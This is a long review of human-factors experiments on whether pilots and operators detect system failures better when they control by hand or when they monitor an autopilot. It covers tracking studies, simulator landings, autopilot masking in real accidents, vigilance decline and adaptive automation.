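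They pursued the idea in an experiment published in 1980, which Gawron also summarises. The second task was now either tracking or mental arithmetic. Watchers became worse at detecting failures when the second task was arithmetic, but not when it was tracking. Controllers became worse when it was tracking. Overall, controllers were again faster than watchers, and this time they were also more accurate.

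The experiment suggests that monitors and controllers depend on different abilities. Arithmetic interferes with monitors, who need to look and think, while a second manual task interferes with controllers, who detect the failure partly by acting. If monitoring were simply the easier job, one would expect the same role to suffer more from any extra work.

The 1980 result only partly fits the 1977 experiment, in which a second tracking task made the watchers worse too. Wickens and Kessel attributed this to the extra display the students had to look at. But participants presumably had to look at the second tracking task in 1980 as well, so the extra display does not explain why the results differed.

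Further support came from *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, in which Micalizzi and Wickens (1980) asked which abilities watching uses up. People did a reaction-time task, responding to a signal as quickly as possible, both on its own and while watching an autopilot for failures. The researchers made the task harder in two ways, by masking the signal so that it was harder to see and by requiring a more complicated response.

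Their method depends on whether two delays add up. As an invented example, suppose the mask slows people by 50 milliseconds when they have nothing else to do. If it also slows them by 50 milliseconds while they watch the autopilot, seeing the signal and watching the autopilot don't compete. If it slows them by 90, the two tasks appear to draw on the same mental resources. Micalizzi and Wickens found that the mask caused a longer delay when people were also watching the autopilot, while the more complicated response caused the same delay in both conditions.

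Watching thus seems to use the abilities needed to perceive a signal but not those needed to respond to it. The experiment compared watching with not watching, so by itself it doesn't show that watching demands more perception than steering does.

Wickens and Kessel concluded from these experiments that automation does not necessarily reduce a person's workload and may only shift it from one kind of ability to another. The kind of other work a pilot has to do therefore matters as much as the amount. A pilot monitoring the autopilot could probably move a lever without much loss, but she might miss a failure if she is calculating fuel in her head. When she flies by hand, a second manual task is the greater problem.

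### How far the results reach

The most secure finding is that controllers reported changes sooner, because all five students showed it and a separate, earlier experiment by Young had a similar result. But five people are very few, especially for estimating the size of the difference in accuracy, and all of them were young men learning to fly. Gawron counts the 1979 article as a further comparison that confirmed the earlier ones, but it has the same title as the 1977 report and probably describes the same experiment, in which case it is not an independent confirmation.

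The students also worked under conditions that favour detection. A failure occurred about every 30 seconds on average, and there was only one kind to look for. The students knew that failures were coming, had practised with the failed cursor, and had seen demonstrations in which a letter F appeared on the screen at the moment of the change. A pilot may go years without seeing a particular fault, and her attention could decline in that time in ways that a trial lasting two and a half minutes can't reveal.

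The task was also simple. Everything the students needed to see was on one small screen, so students who were only monitoring had little use for spare attention. In a cockpit, a monitoring pilot could use it to check other instruments, some of which might reveal the failure first. The students also did not have to diagnose the fault or recover from it, because pressing the trigger repaired the system.

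The simulated autopilot did not adapt to the failure. If it had adapted and masked the change, the monitors' advantage in hits might well have disappeared.

Finally, the experiments used faults that change how a system responds to its controls. Controllers have to steer differently after such a fault, and Wickens and Kessel believed that this is how they notice it. In Ephrath's simulator, the failure gradually pushed the aircraft off its path but did not change its response to the controls. His pilots could correct for it with the movements they were already making, so they would have learned little about it from their own steering. Wickens and Kessel thought this might be why his monitors did better than his controllers.

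## An experiment on whether practice at controlling improves monitoring

Every student in the 1977 experiment both steered and watched, so the experiment could not show whether practice at steering makes people better at watching. It may also have understated the gap between a practised controller and someone who has only watched. Kessel and Wickens therefore trained separate groups, some of which later changed roles, and presented the results at a conference in 1978. Their 1982 journal article, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, appears to describe the same experiment.

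### Three groups over six days

The students used the same kind of cursor and joystick as in 1977, and the failure was again a sudden change in how the cursor responded. Each student took part on six consecutive days.

| Group | Days 1 to 3 | Days 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steered | Watched the autopilot |
| 2 | Watched the autopilot | Steered |
| 3 | Watched the autopilot | Watched the autopilot |

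The first day of each three-day session was for training. Students steered or watched the cursor in both its normal and failed states, and then practised reporting the change. Students in the first group had therefore steered a failed cursor many times before testing began.

On each of the other two days, students did 15 test trials after a few warm-up trials. In five they had no other task, and in ten they also had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred with the other hand. A trial contained five failures on average, so each student faced about 75 a day. After every trial they learned how well they had done. They earned $2.50 an hour, and more if they kept detecting failures well.

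The conference paper gives the number of students as 16 in its summary and 18 in its description of the method. The 1982 article gives 18, and the statistics support that figure. A test that compares two groups in this way has two fewer degrees of freedom than there are people in the two groups combined. Kessel and Wickens's tests have ten, so two groups together had 12 students, which makes six in each of the three groups and 18 in all.

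### Scoring speed and accuracy together

The experiment used the combined score described earlier, which is ten times the area under the ROC curve minus the latency in seconds. Someone who guesses and takes five seconds scores 5 − 5 = 0, and perfect accuracy with no delay would score 10.

Kessel and Wickens multiplied the area by ten because latencies varied about ten times as much as areas, and this gives speed and accuracy roughly equal influence on the score. The choice of multiplier matters when one group is faster and the other more accurate, because a different multiplier could reverse their order. It matters much less when the same group does better on both.

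### Controllers were faster and more accurate

Kessel and Wickens tested the differences between groups with an F ratio, which compares the gap between two groups with the spread of scores within each group. A large F means that ordinary differences between people are unlikely to explain the gap. The last column below gives the probability, calculated from the F ratio, of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

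| Comparison | Who did better | F | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New controllers and new watchers | Controllers | 18.4 | about 0.002 |
| Former watchers now steering and former controllers now watching | Those steering | 6.76 | about 0.03 |
| Former controllers now watching and new watchers | Former controllers | 5.19 | just under 0.05 |
| Former watchers now steering and new controllers | No reliable difference | – | – |
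| Group 3's second session and its first | No reliable difference | – | – |

Kessel and Wickens gave a probability below 0.001 for the comparison of new controllers with new watchers, which is a little too low for an F of 18.4 with groups of six. The result is still solid. The new controllers were reliably faster (F = 13.66) and more accurate (F = 15.55).

The accuracy result differs from that of 1977, when controllers were quicker but watchers caught more of the failures. The controllers' lead in the combined score was about five times as large as in 1977. The watchers did about as well as the 1977 watchers, so the lead grew because the controllers did better.

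Kessel and Wickens attributed the improvement to the use of separate groups. Students who alternated between the roles in 1977 had learned to watch for visual signs, and Kessel and Wickens thought they kept relying on these signs when they steered and neglected more useful information from their own movements. Students who only steered had not formed this habit.

The second group's results cast doubt on this explanation. These students spent three days learning to detect failures by eye before they began to steer, so they should have had the same bad habit. Yet they detected failures at least as well as students who steered from the start. The explanation could still be right if the interference arises only when people learn both roles at once. The improvement itself is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing six students with five from another experiment. The reported result (t =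 2.18, 9 degrees of freedom) is significant at the 5% level only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction.

### Practice helped in one direction

The students who had steered for three days were better at watching than students who were watching for the first time, which is evidence that practice at controlling improves monitoring. But the result was only just significant, with an F of 5.19 against the 4.96 needed for groups of this size. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from almost nothing to about twice what Kessel and Wickens observed. The same interval for the advantage of new controllers over new watchers runs from half to one and a half times the observed gap.

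Practice at watching improved steering much less. The former watchers did better than new controllers on the first day of testing, but the two groups were level by the second. The first-day lead could have come from factors that have little to do with detecting failures, such as familiarity with the screen, the trigger and the second task.

In the second session, the students who were steering detected failures better than the former controllers who were watching, although the gap was smaller than in the first session. Steering therefore seems to teach people something that remains useful when they watch, and also to give them information while they steer that no watcher has.

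### What a former controller may have learned

Kessel and Wickens thought that a controller has three advantages over a watcher: a more exact internal model, the feel of his own movements, and the ability to test a suspicion by moving the stick and seeing whether the cursor responds as it should. Someone who switches from steering to watching loses the last two, so any benefit he keeps should come from the internal model.

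When the failed cursor strays to the left and the autopilot pushes it back, the cursor hardly moves at first and then runs past the target. A student who has steered the failed cursor has overshot in the same way himself, so he may recognise what this behaviour means when he watches the autopilot. A student who has only watched has seen cursors overshoot too, but he has never known how hard anyone was pushing. He may put the overshoot down to the random disturbance and wait for more evidence.

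This may be why three more days of watching helped the third group so little. Watchers did improve between the first and second day of testing, and they had plenty of opportunity to learn, with regular feedback and about 75 failures a day. But they always saw the cursor's movements without knowing exactly what had caused them, so they may have learned little more from further examples.

The 1982 article concludes that watchers who have steered rely on different perceptual cues, or signs of failure, than watchers who have not. One result from 1978 may support this. The second manual task did not harm detection in students' first session of watching, but in their second session it harmed detection about as much as it did among students who were steering. Wickens and Kessel found in 1980 that a second manual task interfered with controllers but not with watchers, so a watcher who suffers from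 one seems to be detecting failures somewhat as a controller does. He might, for example, be working out which way he would move the stick.

The result is hard to interpret because Kessel and Wickens refer to the second-session watchers as "groups", which seems to include the students who had never steered. If the second task hurt those students as much as the former controllers, experience of steering can't be the cause. The finding also limits the benefit of practice, whatever its cause. New watchers did no worse with a second task, so the former controllers' lead over them must have shrunk. Kessel and Wickens tested that lead statistically only on the trials without a second task.

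They inferred the students' internal models from how well the students detected failures, and did not measure the models separately. *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* describes an experiment by Jagacinski and Miller, also from 1978, that tried to measure such models. Participants controlled a system simple enough for the researchers to see where the participants' expectations were wrong. Their internal models were inaccurate but changed in an orderly way with practice. The same method might show whether former controllers have more exact models than people who have only watched. But it restricts what the operator can do, and Micalizzi thought this might limit how far the results apply elsewhere.

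Kessel and Wickens concluded that people develop relatively independent models by steering and by watching. This is consistent with the finding that practice at watching did not help steering, but it does not easily explain why practice at steering helped watching, since a separate model should be of no use in the other role. A simpler explanation is that a controller learns most of what a watcher learns and a good deal more.

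### Whether the students had merely got used to the laboratory

The first group had already spent three days in the laboratory when they began to watch, while the new watchers they were compared with had only just arrived. Kessel and Wickens recognised that the former controllers might have done better because they were familiar with the equipment and the routine, so they included a third group. Its members had also spent three days in the laboratory before their second session, but they did no better than in their first, so familiarity alone did not seem to help.

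The second group's results strengthen this answer. Its members were also used to the laboratory when they changed roles, but their advantage over newcomers was gone by the second day of testing.

But Kessel and Wickens did not report the most direct test, a comparison of the first and third groups on days 4 to 6. By then, both groups had spent equal time in the laboratory and both were watching, so they differed only in whether they had steered. Kessel and Wickens instead showed that former controllers were reliably better than new watchers, and that the third group did not reliably improve. These results do not establish that the former controllers were better than the third group. Familiarity might have raised the third group's scores by half as much as the first group's lead over the new watchers. With six students, a gain of that size could easily have failed to reach significance, yet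 it would account for half of the apparent benefit of steering.

A comparison with the 1977 experiment also casts doubt on the benefit. Everyone in that experiment both steered and watched, so if steering makes people better watchers, they should have outperformed the 1978 watchers who had never steered. Kessel and Wickens found the two sets of scores almost identical and did not discuss the problem this poses. Perhaps students who alternate between roles learn less from steering than students who concentrate on it for three days, or perhaps the 1978 students happened to be better. A comparison between different people in different years can't settle the question, but it is another reason to be cautious about a result that only just reached significance.

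### Recent practice and practice long ago

The experiment is relevant to Bainbridge's worry that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained by running plants by hand. The first group resembles those operators, and the third resembles their successors, who have never controlled a plant by hand. The results support her to the extent that the first group monitored better.

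The experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. Group 1 stopped steering on day 3 and finished the experiment on day 6. Their detection was still improving between the two days of testing, so the benefit did not disappear within three days, but an operator might go for months or years without controlling the plant. Testing this would require bringing the students back after months in which some had continued to watch and others had done nothing. Research on whether pilots keep their manual skills after years with automation concerns a different loss, because a pilot might fly less smoothly and still recognise a fault.

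The former controllers also had to watch for the same failure they had steered through. That is the most favourable case for transfer, because they knew exactly what the failed cursor did. Operators most need their knowledge of a plant when a fault is new to them, and Kessel and Wickens could have tested whether practice also helped with a new fault by introducing a different failure in the second session.

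As in 1977, the students only had to notice the failure. The benefit of steering might be larger for diagnosis and recovery than for detection, since a person who has handled a failed system knows how to correct it as well as what it looks like. The second group came closest to showing this when its members took over the steering, but they first had a day of training, which a person taking over from a failing autopilot does not get.

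The amount of practice needed is also unknown. All the former controllers had three days of practice, and over two of those days they faced about 150 failures in total. An hour of steering might have produced none of the benefit, or it might have produced most of it, which would make Bainbridge's proposal of a short period of manual control in each shift look efficient. No group steered for all six days, so the experiment can't show whether controllers were still improving when they stopped.

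### Later studies

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-group experiment, and later researchers have mostly cited it for the comparison between controllers and watchers. Gawron cites the 1982 article as further evidence that watchers are slower, but doesn't mention what happened when people changed roles. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) also cites it for the speed of controllers. In that study, 20 licensed pilots had to detect gradual faults while flying by hand and on autopilot. All of them had learned to fly by hand, so the study can't show how well someone without that experience would monitor.

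An experiment with a different kind of work supports the broader idea that people learn more by taking part. Gawron describes a 2000 study by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults in a ship's systems with a computer aid. One version of the aid required students to enter readings from the affected parts before it gave advice, while the other did the whole diagnosis itself. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic version took more incorrect actions. When the researchers removed the aid, the students who had entered readings approached the faults in a more structured way.

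These students moved from using a machine to working without it, whereas Kessel and Wickens's first group moved from working by hand to watching a machine. The study is therefore more relevant to whether people can take over from a machine than to whether they can monitor one. A structured approach does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, and Gawron does not report whether the students who had entered readings solved more of the problems.

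## Flight simulators: when the autopilot reveals a failure and when it hides one

In the tracking experiments, students who steered noticed failures sooner than students who watched. Two studies of professional pilots in flight simulators, published in 1968 and 1977, found the opposite. The pilots had a harder task than the students and faced different kinds of failure, so both sets of results may be right.

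### An autopilot that stops and an autopilot that drifts

In *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information*, Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues (1968) investigated how much warning equipment an airliner needs to land when the pilots can't see the runway. Eighteen airline pilots each flew 39 landing approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator with frosted windows. The autopilot flew the aircraft, and on 24 of the approaches it failed in either pitch or roll. The pilot had to call out the failure, disconnect that axis and fly it by hand while the autopilot kept flying the other. At least 20 seconds later, one of the captain's instruments failed too. On 12 other approaches, an instrument failed while the autopilot was flying both axes.

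Pilots were worse at detecting the instrument faults when they were flying one axis by hand. Some of these faults produced the same readings as accurate flying. For example, when the signal for the descent path failed, the needle moved to the centre, as it does when the aircraft is exactly on the path, and only a warning flag showed that the reading was false.

This comparison favours passive monitoring, but it is confounded because every pilot flying by hand, and none of those with both axes automated, had just dealt with a failed autopilot. Some of the pilots flying by hand may have missed the instrument fault because they were still thinking about the autopilot.

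How well pilots detect an autopilot failure depends heavily on the kind of failure. In half of the simulated failures, the autopilot stopped responding and left the controls alone. In the other half, it also moved the controls slowly the wrong way, making the aircraft pitch or roll at about a quarter of a degree per second. Pilots had 30 seconds to report a failure before it counted as a miss.

| Failures missed, out of 72 in each cell | No warning | Caution light | Caution light and a panel naming the fault |
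|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot stopped | 21 | 16 | 2 |
| Autopilot drifted | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In total, pilots missed 39 of the 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped and 5 of the 216 in which it drifted. When there was no warning, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to respond to a stopped autopilot and 7.2 seconds to a drifting one.

An autopilot that has stopped looks much like a working one that has nothing to correct. The pilot has to notice a missing correction, which takes time because the aircraft strays only as fast as the wind and its own small imbalances push it. A drifting autopilot, by contrast, moves the wheel and tilts the wings. By the time pilots responded to a roll failure, the bank had changed by almost 9 degrees if the autopilot had drifted but only about 3 degrees if it had stopped. Yet with no warning equipment, the aircraft slid about 30 feet sideways after the autopilot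 stopped, twice as far as when it drifted, because the pilots took longer to react.

The caution light helped surprisingly little. It came on five seconds after the failure, so pilots had plenty of time to see it, but it did not show what had failed, so they still had to search for the fault. Vreuls and colleagues also thought it was poorly placed, among lights that came on during every normal approach. The panel, which showed which axis was faulty, almost eliminated the misses. All the pilots flew without warnings first, so practice may explain part of the improvement over flying without warnings. But the order of the light and the panel alternated between pilots, so practice can't easily explain the difference between those two.

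The pilots also knew that nearly every approach would include a failure, yet when they had no warning they missed 29% of the cases in which the autopilot stopped. One of them called that condition "a very dangerous situation". Pilots on an ordinary flight, who expect the autopilot to work, would presumably miss more.

### Blind landings with part of the flying automated

In *Investigation of Pilot's Role and Display Requirements in Automatic Landings*, a progress report to NASA, Curry (1974) pointed out that Young had found people worse at detecting failures when they watched a system than when they controlled it, while Vreuls and colleagues had found the opposite. His group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was building a simulator to investigate the question. They suspected that how much of the flying the pilot did and how busy he was both mattered, and they wanted to measure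 both.

To measure how busy a pilot was, they put two small red lights at the edge of his view. One of them came on at random moments, and he had up to two seconds to switch it off with his thumb. A pilot struggling with the aircraft would be slow to do this or forget. Curry chose this task because earlier work suggested that it used only about 5% of a person's capacity, so it should hardly interfere with the flying.

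*Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (Ephrath and Curry, 1977) reports an experiment in which, according to Gawron, 15 professional pilots landed a simulator with no view of the runway. The autopilot controlled the sideways movement, the up-and-down movement, both, or neither. There was either no wind, a 5-knot wind with gusts to 15 knots, or a 10-knot wind with gusts to 30. A failure affected one of these two axes, or nothing failed.

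Pilots detected failures significantly faster when the autopilot was flying the affected axis than when they were flying it by hand and the failure was comparable. The only failures they missed were in axes they were flying by hand. They were therefore both faster and more accurate when monitoring, whereas in the 1977 tracking experiment the participants in active control were faster but missed more failures. Leaving the misses out of the average detection time may make detection during hand-flying look faster than it was.

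Workload was lowest when pilots only monitored and highest when they flew by hand. Ephrath and Curry's own summary states this explicitly, so Gawron's review, which gives the opposite result, appears to be mistaken. Gusts made the pilots busier and slowed their detection of failures.

Ephrath and Curry concluded that flying an axis by hand made its failures harder to detect, and not only because it made pilots busier. They compared detection times across levels of workload. If only workload mattered, then a pilot watching the autopilot in strong gusts, for example, should take as long to notice a failure as an equally busy pilot flying by hand in still air. But detection time did not rise steadily with workload.

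The pattern of misses supports them. In some landings, pilots had to fly one axis by hand while the autopilot flew the other, and none of these pilots missed a failure in the automated axis. If a shortage of attention were the main problem, busy pilots would probably neglect the axis they weren't steering.

### When steering supplies a clue

Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, brought the opposing results together. As van den Eijkel and colleagues summarise the chapter, people who steered were quicker to notice a change in how a simple tracking task responded, while people who watched were quicker to notice a large jet straying from its proper heading or pitch. Young had run the 1969 tracking experiment and Ephrath the simulated landings.

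Gawron quotes two attempts to explain the difference. In 1976 Thomas Sheridan advised designers to keep a person in control when the error on the display isn't enough to reveal a failure, or when the person can find out what has changed by moving the controls. He advised them to let the machine steer when steering would take so much attention that the person neglects other displays on which the failure would appear. In 1981 William Rouse suggested that controlling helps if it provides clues to the failure and the workload is low enough for the person to use them, and that otherwise it only takes attention away from finding failures.

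Rouse's suggestion fits the main results. In Wickens and Kessel's experiment, steering gave students evidence of the changed response without keeping them from looking at anything else they needed. In Ephrath's landings, the failure only pushed the aircraft off its path. A pilot flying by hand in gusty wind is already correcting for such pushes, so one more gentle push looks like wind. Correcting it removes much of the evidence of the failure from his instruments.

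The evidence for Rouse's condition is stronger on clues than on attention. In Wickens and Kessel's 1977 experiment, a second task harmed controllers and watchers about equally. If controllers needed spare attention to use their clues, the task should have reduced their lead. The 1980 experiment by Wickens and Kessel suggests that the kind of extra work matters too, so Rouse's condition should probably require spare capacity of the right kind. Gusts slowed the pilots in Ephrath and Curry's landings, but they also made the failure harder to tell from the weather, so that result doesn't settle how much attention matters.

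Gawron instead attributes the conflict to task complexity. Watching was better in the complex task of landing an aircraft, while controlling was better in the simple task of tracking a cursor. The experiments so far don't distinguish this account from Rouse's, because the landing and tracking studies differed in the task, the failure and the participants. A test would need to introduce a changed response in a full cockpit, or a gentle push in a tracking task, and compare the two roles.

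Rouse's suggestion also risks fitting any result. If controllers detect failures better than monitors, one can say that steering must have given them clues, and if they do worse, that it can't have. To test the suggestion, researchers have to say beforehand which failures will provide clues. They can do this by separating failures that change how the aircraft responds from those that disturb its path. Ice on the wings, for example, changes how an aircraft responds to its controls, so a pilot flying by hand should notice it sooner than one watching the autopilot. Flying by hand shouldn't give her that advantage in noticing a slow drift to one side.

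### How an autopilot hides a fault

Ephrath's watchers did well because the failure showed on their instruments. A working autopilot can hide a fault by correcting for it as fast as it develops, as Bainbridge warned.

van den Eijkel (2023), in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives an example from a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. The left engine loses all its power over one minute, and the aircraft begins to turn and roll to the left. If the pilot is flying by hand and does nothing, the aircraft is banking at 45 degrees after 22 seconds, which nobody could overlook. If the autopilot is on, it gradually turns the control wheel to the right to stay on its heading. After 50 seconds the main display still shows no bank. After a minute the wheel is at 30 degrees. Twelve seconds later,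 if the pilot still hasn't done anything, the aircraft has lost so much speed that it goes into a spin.

Some signs of the fault remain when the autopilot is on. The aircraft flies slightly sideways, its speed falls and the engine gauges drop. But the autopilot removes the most obvious sign, the tilt of the wings. The fault shows instead in the position of the wheel, which a pilot may not look at.

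Van den Eijkel describes two accidents in which this happened, the first based on the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. In February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP bound for Los Angeles, was cruising at 41,000 feet when the outermost engine on its right wing lost power. The crew noticed and tried to restart it, but failed. The autopilot stayed on and steered against the roll caused by the dead engine, while the aircraft slowly lost speed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, that correction disappeared, and he did not steer against the roll in time. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell 30,000 feet, with forces of more than five times gravity, before the crew regained control. Part of the horizontal tail had broken off and the landing gear doors were missing.

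The investigators concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control of the airplane". They also blamed fatigue, the crew's handling of the engine failure and too much reliance on the autopilot. The crew had detected the engine failure, but the autopilot hid how much steering the aircraft needed to stay level, which the captain had to know when he took over. An engine alarm would not have prevented this loss of situation awareness.

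Van den Eijkel argues that the signs might have been clearer to a crew flying by hand, who would have felt themselves correcting more and more. This is plausible, but a pilot can adapt to a gradual change without noticing it, as some participants in tracking experiments did. A captain flying by hand would at least have already been making the correction when the aircraft needed it.

In January 2021 a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 was climbing away from Jakarta in a gentle right turn when the left engine's thrust lever began to move back while the right one stayed at climb power. The autopilot steered right but couldn't hold the turn, and the aircraft began to roll slowly to the left. The crew did not notice until a bank angle alert warned them. By then the wheel was turned fully to the right, and van den Eijkel thinks this made them believe that the aircraft was banking too far to the right. The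 pilot steered hard left, which rolled the aircraft onto its back, and everyone on board died. On this account, the wheel's position could have revealed the fault but misled the crew, because they took it as a sign of the aircraft's bank and not of the autopilot's attempt to correct it.

In its guidance to manufacturers, the US Federal Aviation Administration says that an autopilot on a large aircraft need not switch off whenever conditions are difficult, because it may help the crew a great deal, but that designers should consider whether it could hide a hazard. For smaller aircraft, it advises pilots to consider not using the autopilot when they can see any ice, because it may hide changes they would otherwise feel in the controls. Van den Eijkel objects that neither document describes what those changes feel like or how a pilot should look for them while the autopilot is on.

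### Masked faults in the Delft simulator

Van den Eijkel tested whether masking delays detection, and he and his colleagues also published the experiment as a paper in 2025. Twenty licensed pilots, nearly all of them airline captains or first officers, flew a moving simulator set up as the light twin-propeller aircraft. Each pilot met two faults, once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot holding heading and altitude. One was the engine failure described above, and the other was a build-up of ice that made the nose tend to rise and weakened the control that pushes it down. When ice built up with the autopilot on, the control column moved slowly forward to keep the nose down and reached its limit after 92 seconds, and then the aircraft stalled.

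To keep the pilots from hunting for faults, the researchers told them that the purpose was to judge how realistic the simulator was, and mixed the four test flights with two normal flights and two in which a different instrument failed. They varied the order so that half the pilots met each fault first while flying by hand and half met it first on autopilot. The pilots talked aloud as though they had a copilot, and the researchers timed how long they took to mention that something was wrong.

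| Fault and role | Average detection time | Range | Most common first clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure, by hand | 20.8 seconds | 8 to 42 | Movement of the aircraft (13 of 20 pilots) |
| Engine failure, autopilot | 20.4 seconds | 9 to 39 | Engine pressure gauge (13 of 20) |
| Ice, by hand | 69.8 seconds | 37 to 92 | Nose tending to rise (20 of 20) |
| Ice, autopilot | 77.7 seconds | 52 to 95 | Movement of the control column (12 of 20) |

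Pilots detected the engine failure equally fast in both roles. When they flew by hand, most felt the aircraft pull to one side and had to correct it, whereas most of those watching the autopilot saw the pressure gauge fall. The autopilot hid the pull, but van den Eijkel and colleagues take this difference as a sign that it also left pilots free to check their other instruments. Pilots watching the autopilot still had to work the throttle themselves, as there was no automatic one, and five of them first noticed that the speed was dropping.

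No instrument showed the ice, so a watcher's spare attention was less useful. Pilots noticed it about eight seconds sooner when flying by hand, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.058). More worryingly, with the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots noticed nothing until the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand.

Rouse's suggestion predicts these results, and they come from a full cockpit, so complexity alone doesn't decide which role is better. Steering helped slightly in detecting the fault that changed how the aircraft responded and had no other sign, but it didn't help with the fault that also showed on the gauges. The experiment's support for the suggestion is modest because it tested only two faults and found one doubtful difference.

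The two pilots who stalled while flying by hand show that manual control does not always reveal a failure. They seem to have hidden the fault from themselves by pushing the nose down or adjusting the trim, which takes the pressure off the controls, without noticing that they were doing so more and more.

The clearest result was that pilots who rested their hands on the control column during the icing flight on autopilot noticed the ice sooner. Their median detection time was 69 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for the others (p = 0.008). Two of the 13 pilots with their hands on the column noticed the ice only after the stall had begun, compared with six of the seven without. Holding the column let pilots feel the autopilot's corrections, which gave them some of the evidence they would have had when flying manually.

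The researchers did not choose which pilots held the column, though, so attentive pilots may simply be more likely to hold it. Holding the wheel did not help with the engine failure. More than half the pilots were doing so, but none mentioned the wheel's movement as the first clue, probably because the gauge had already shown the fault.

Pilots who noticed the effects of the ice often misdiagnosed them, blaming a fault in the trim, a jammed control or cargo that had shifted. Only six suggested ice, whereas all 20 correctly identified the engine failure. An airline pilot might do better in the aircraft she flies every week than in an unfamiliar one. She would also have alarms for an engine failure or an approaching stall, which the researchers left out.

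They note that the column moved with the autopilot's corrections in this simulator, as it does in most aircraft today. In newer designs with electronic controls, the pilot's controls increasingly stay still while the autopilot flies. The 12 pilots who detected the ice from the column would not have had that clue in such an aircraft, and nothing else in the Delft simulator would have shown them the problem before the stall.

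## Watching automation that seldom fails

The students in the tracking experiments faced a failure about every 30 seconds, and the Delft pilots faced a fault on six of their eight flights. People who supervise automation in real use wait far longer for a failure, perhaps years. Neither a good understanding of the system nor signs of failure in plain view will help a supervisor who has stopped looking.

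### Mackworth's clock

Psychologists were studying people who wait for rare events before most workplaces had much automation. In 1948 Norman Mackworth, whose work Bainbridge later relied on, published an experiment inspired by the radar operator's job. People watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one each second. They had to report when it made a double step, which happened about a dozen times in half an hour. After about half an hour they began to miss more of the double steps, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) point to thousands of laboratory experiments on the effect and note that most of the decline usually happens within the first 15 minutes.

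Researchers disagree about why people's monitoring declines. Some think that keeping watch is hard work and uses up mental energy faster than people can recover it. Others think that monotony lets the mind drift. A more recent explanation is that the decline is a sensible adjustment. People learn how seldom anything happens and turn their attention to something more likely to be useful. If that is right, people will watch a machine less as it becomes more reliable.

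According to Gawron, stimulants, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock all improved detection in vigilance experiments, which suggests that alertness matters. Making the signals longer, stronger or more frequent also helped. Frequent signals could help by keeping people awake or by giving them a reason to look, so this evidence doesn't settle the disagreement.

Engineers can't make real failures more frequent to help the people watching for them. According to Grier (2003), 2% to 5% of the events in a typical laboratory vigilance task are signals that people must report, and the share in real work may be lower. Real operators also rarely watch one display continuously, because they have other jobs to do.

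### Three jobs at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how people monitor automation while doing other tasks. Forty participants used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. For some participants, the routine's reliability, defined as the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed low or stayed high throughout. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

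After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using automation whose reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent. In some of the constant conditions, reliability was low throughout, so the finding concerns how predictable the automation was as well as how seldom it failed.

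In a second experiment, participants had only the monitoring to do, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people neglected the automation when other work competed for their attention, not simply because they trusted it. Mackworth's participants, by contrast, got worse with nothing else to do. His task may have been harder to sustain because a double step is over in a second.

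Gawron describes a comparison with manual control that Parasuraman and others summarised in 1996. Participants again did the tracking and fuel management by hand. They detected 70% of the engine malfunctions when they also managed the engines by hand, but less than 40% when they monitored an automatic routine that managed the engines. Pilots detected less than 60%, apparently also while monitoring, so experience did not make up for the difference.

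This comparison favours active control, but the two roles also differed in how often people had a malfunction to detect. A person doing the engine task by hand has to deal with every malfunction, while a monitor has to deal only with those the automation missed. People detect frequent signals better, so some of the 30-point gap may come from the rarity of the monitor's signals rather than from the role. Separating the two effects would require a group that did the engine task by hand but met malfunctions as rarely as the monitors met automation failures.

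Despite the gap, people may still be safer with the automation. If the routine catches 90 of 100 malfunctions and a monitor catches 40% of the other ten, the total is 94, compared with 70 for a person working by hand. At these rates, any routine that catches more than half of the malfunctions improves the total. The calculation assumes that all malfunctions are equally serious, so it would mislead if the routine handled the harmless ones and left the dangerous ones to the person.

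### Ten minutes of doing the job by hand

If constant automation makes people stop checking, designers could switch the job between person and machine from time to time. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe this approach, called adaptive automation, as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks.

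Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested how temporary manual control affects monitoring over three half-hour sessions of the same kind of simulation. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the machine. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly took it over. Control groups left it to the machine throughout.

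Every group detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more, although they were again only monitoring the automated engine task.

The poor monitors probably did not improve by chance alone. People chosen for a bad score tend to do better next time, because part of the bad score was bad luck. But the other adaptive group also improved, and its members took over the engine task regardless of their scores.

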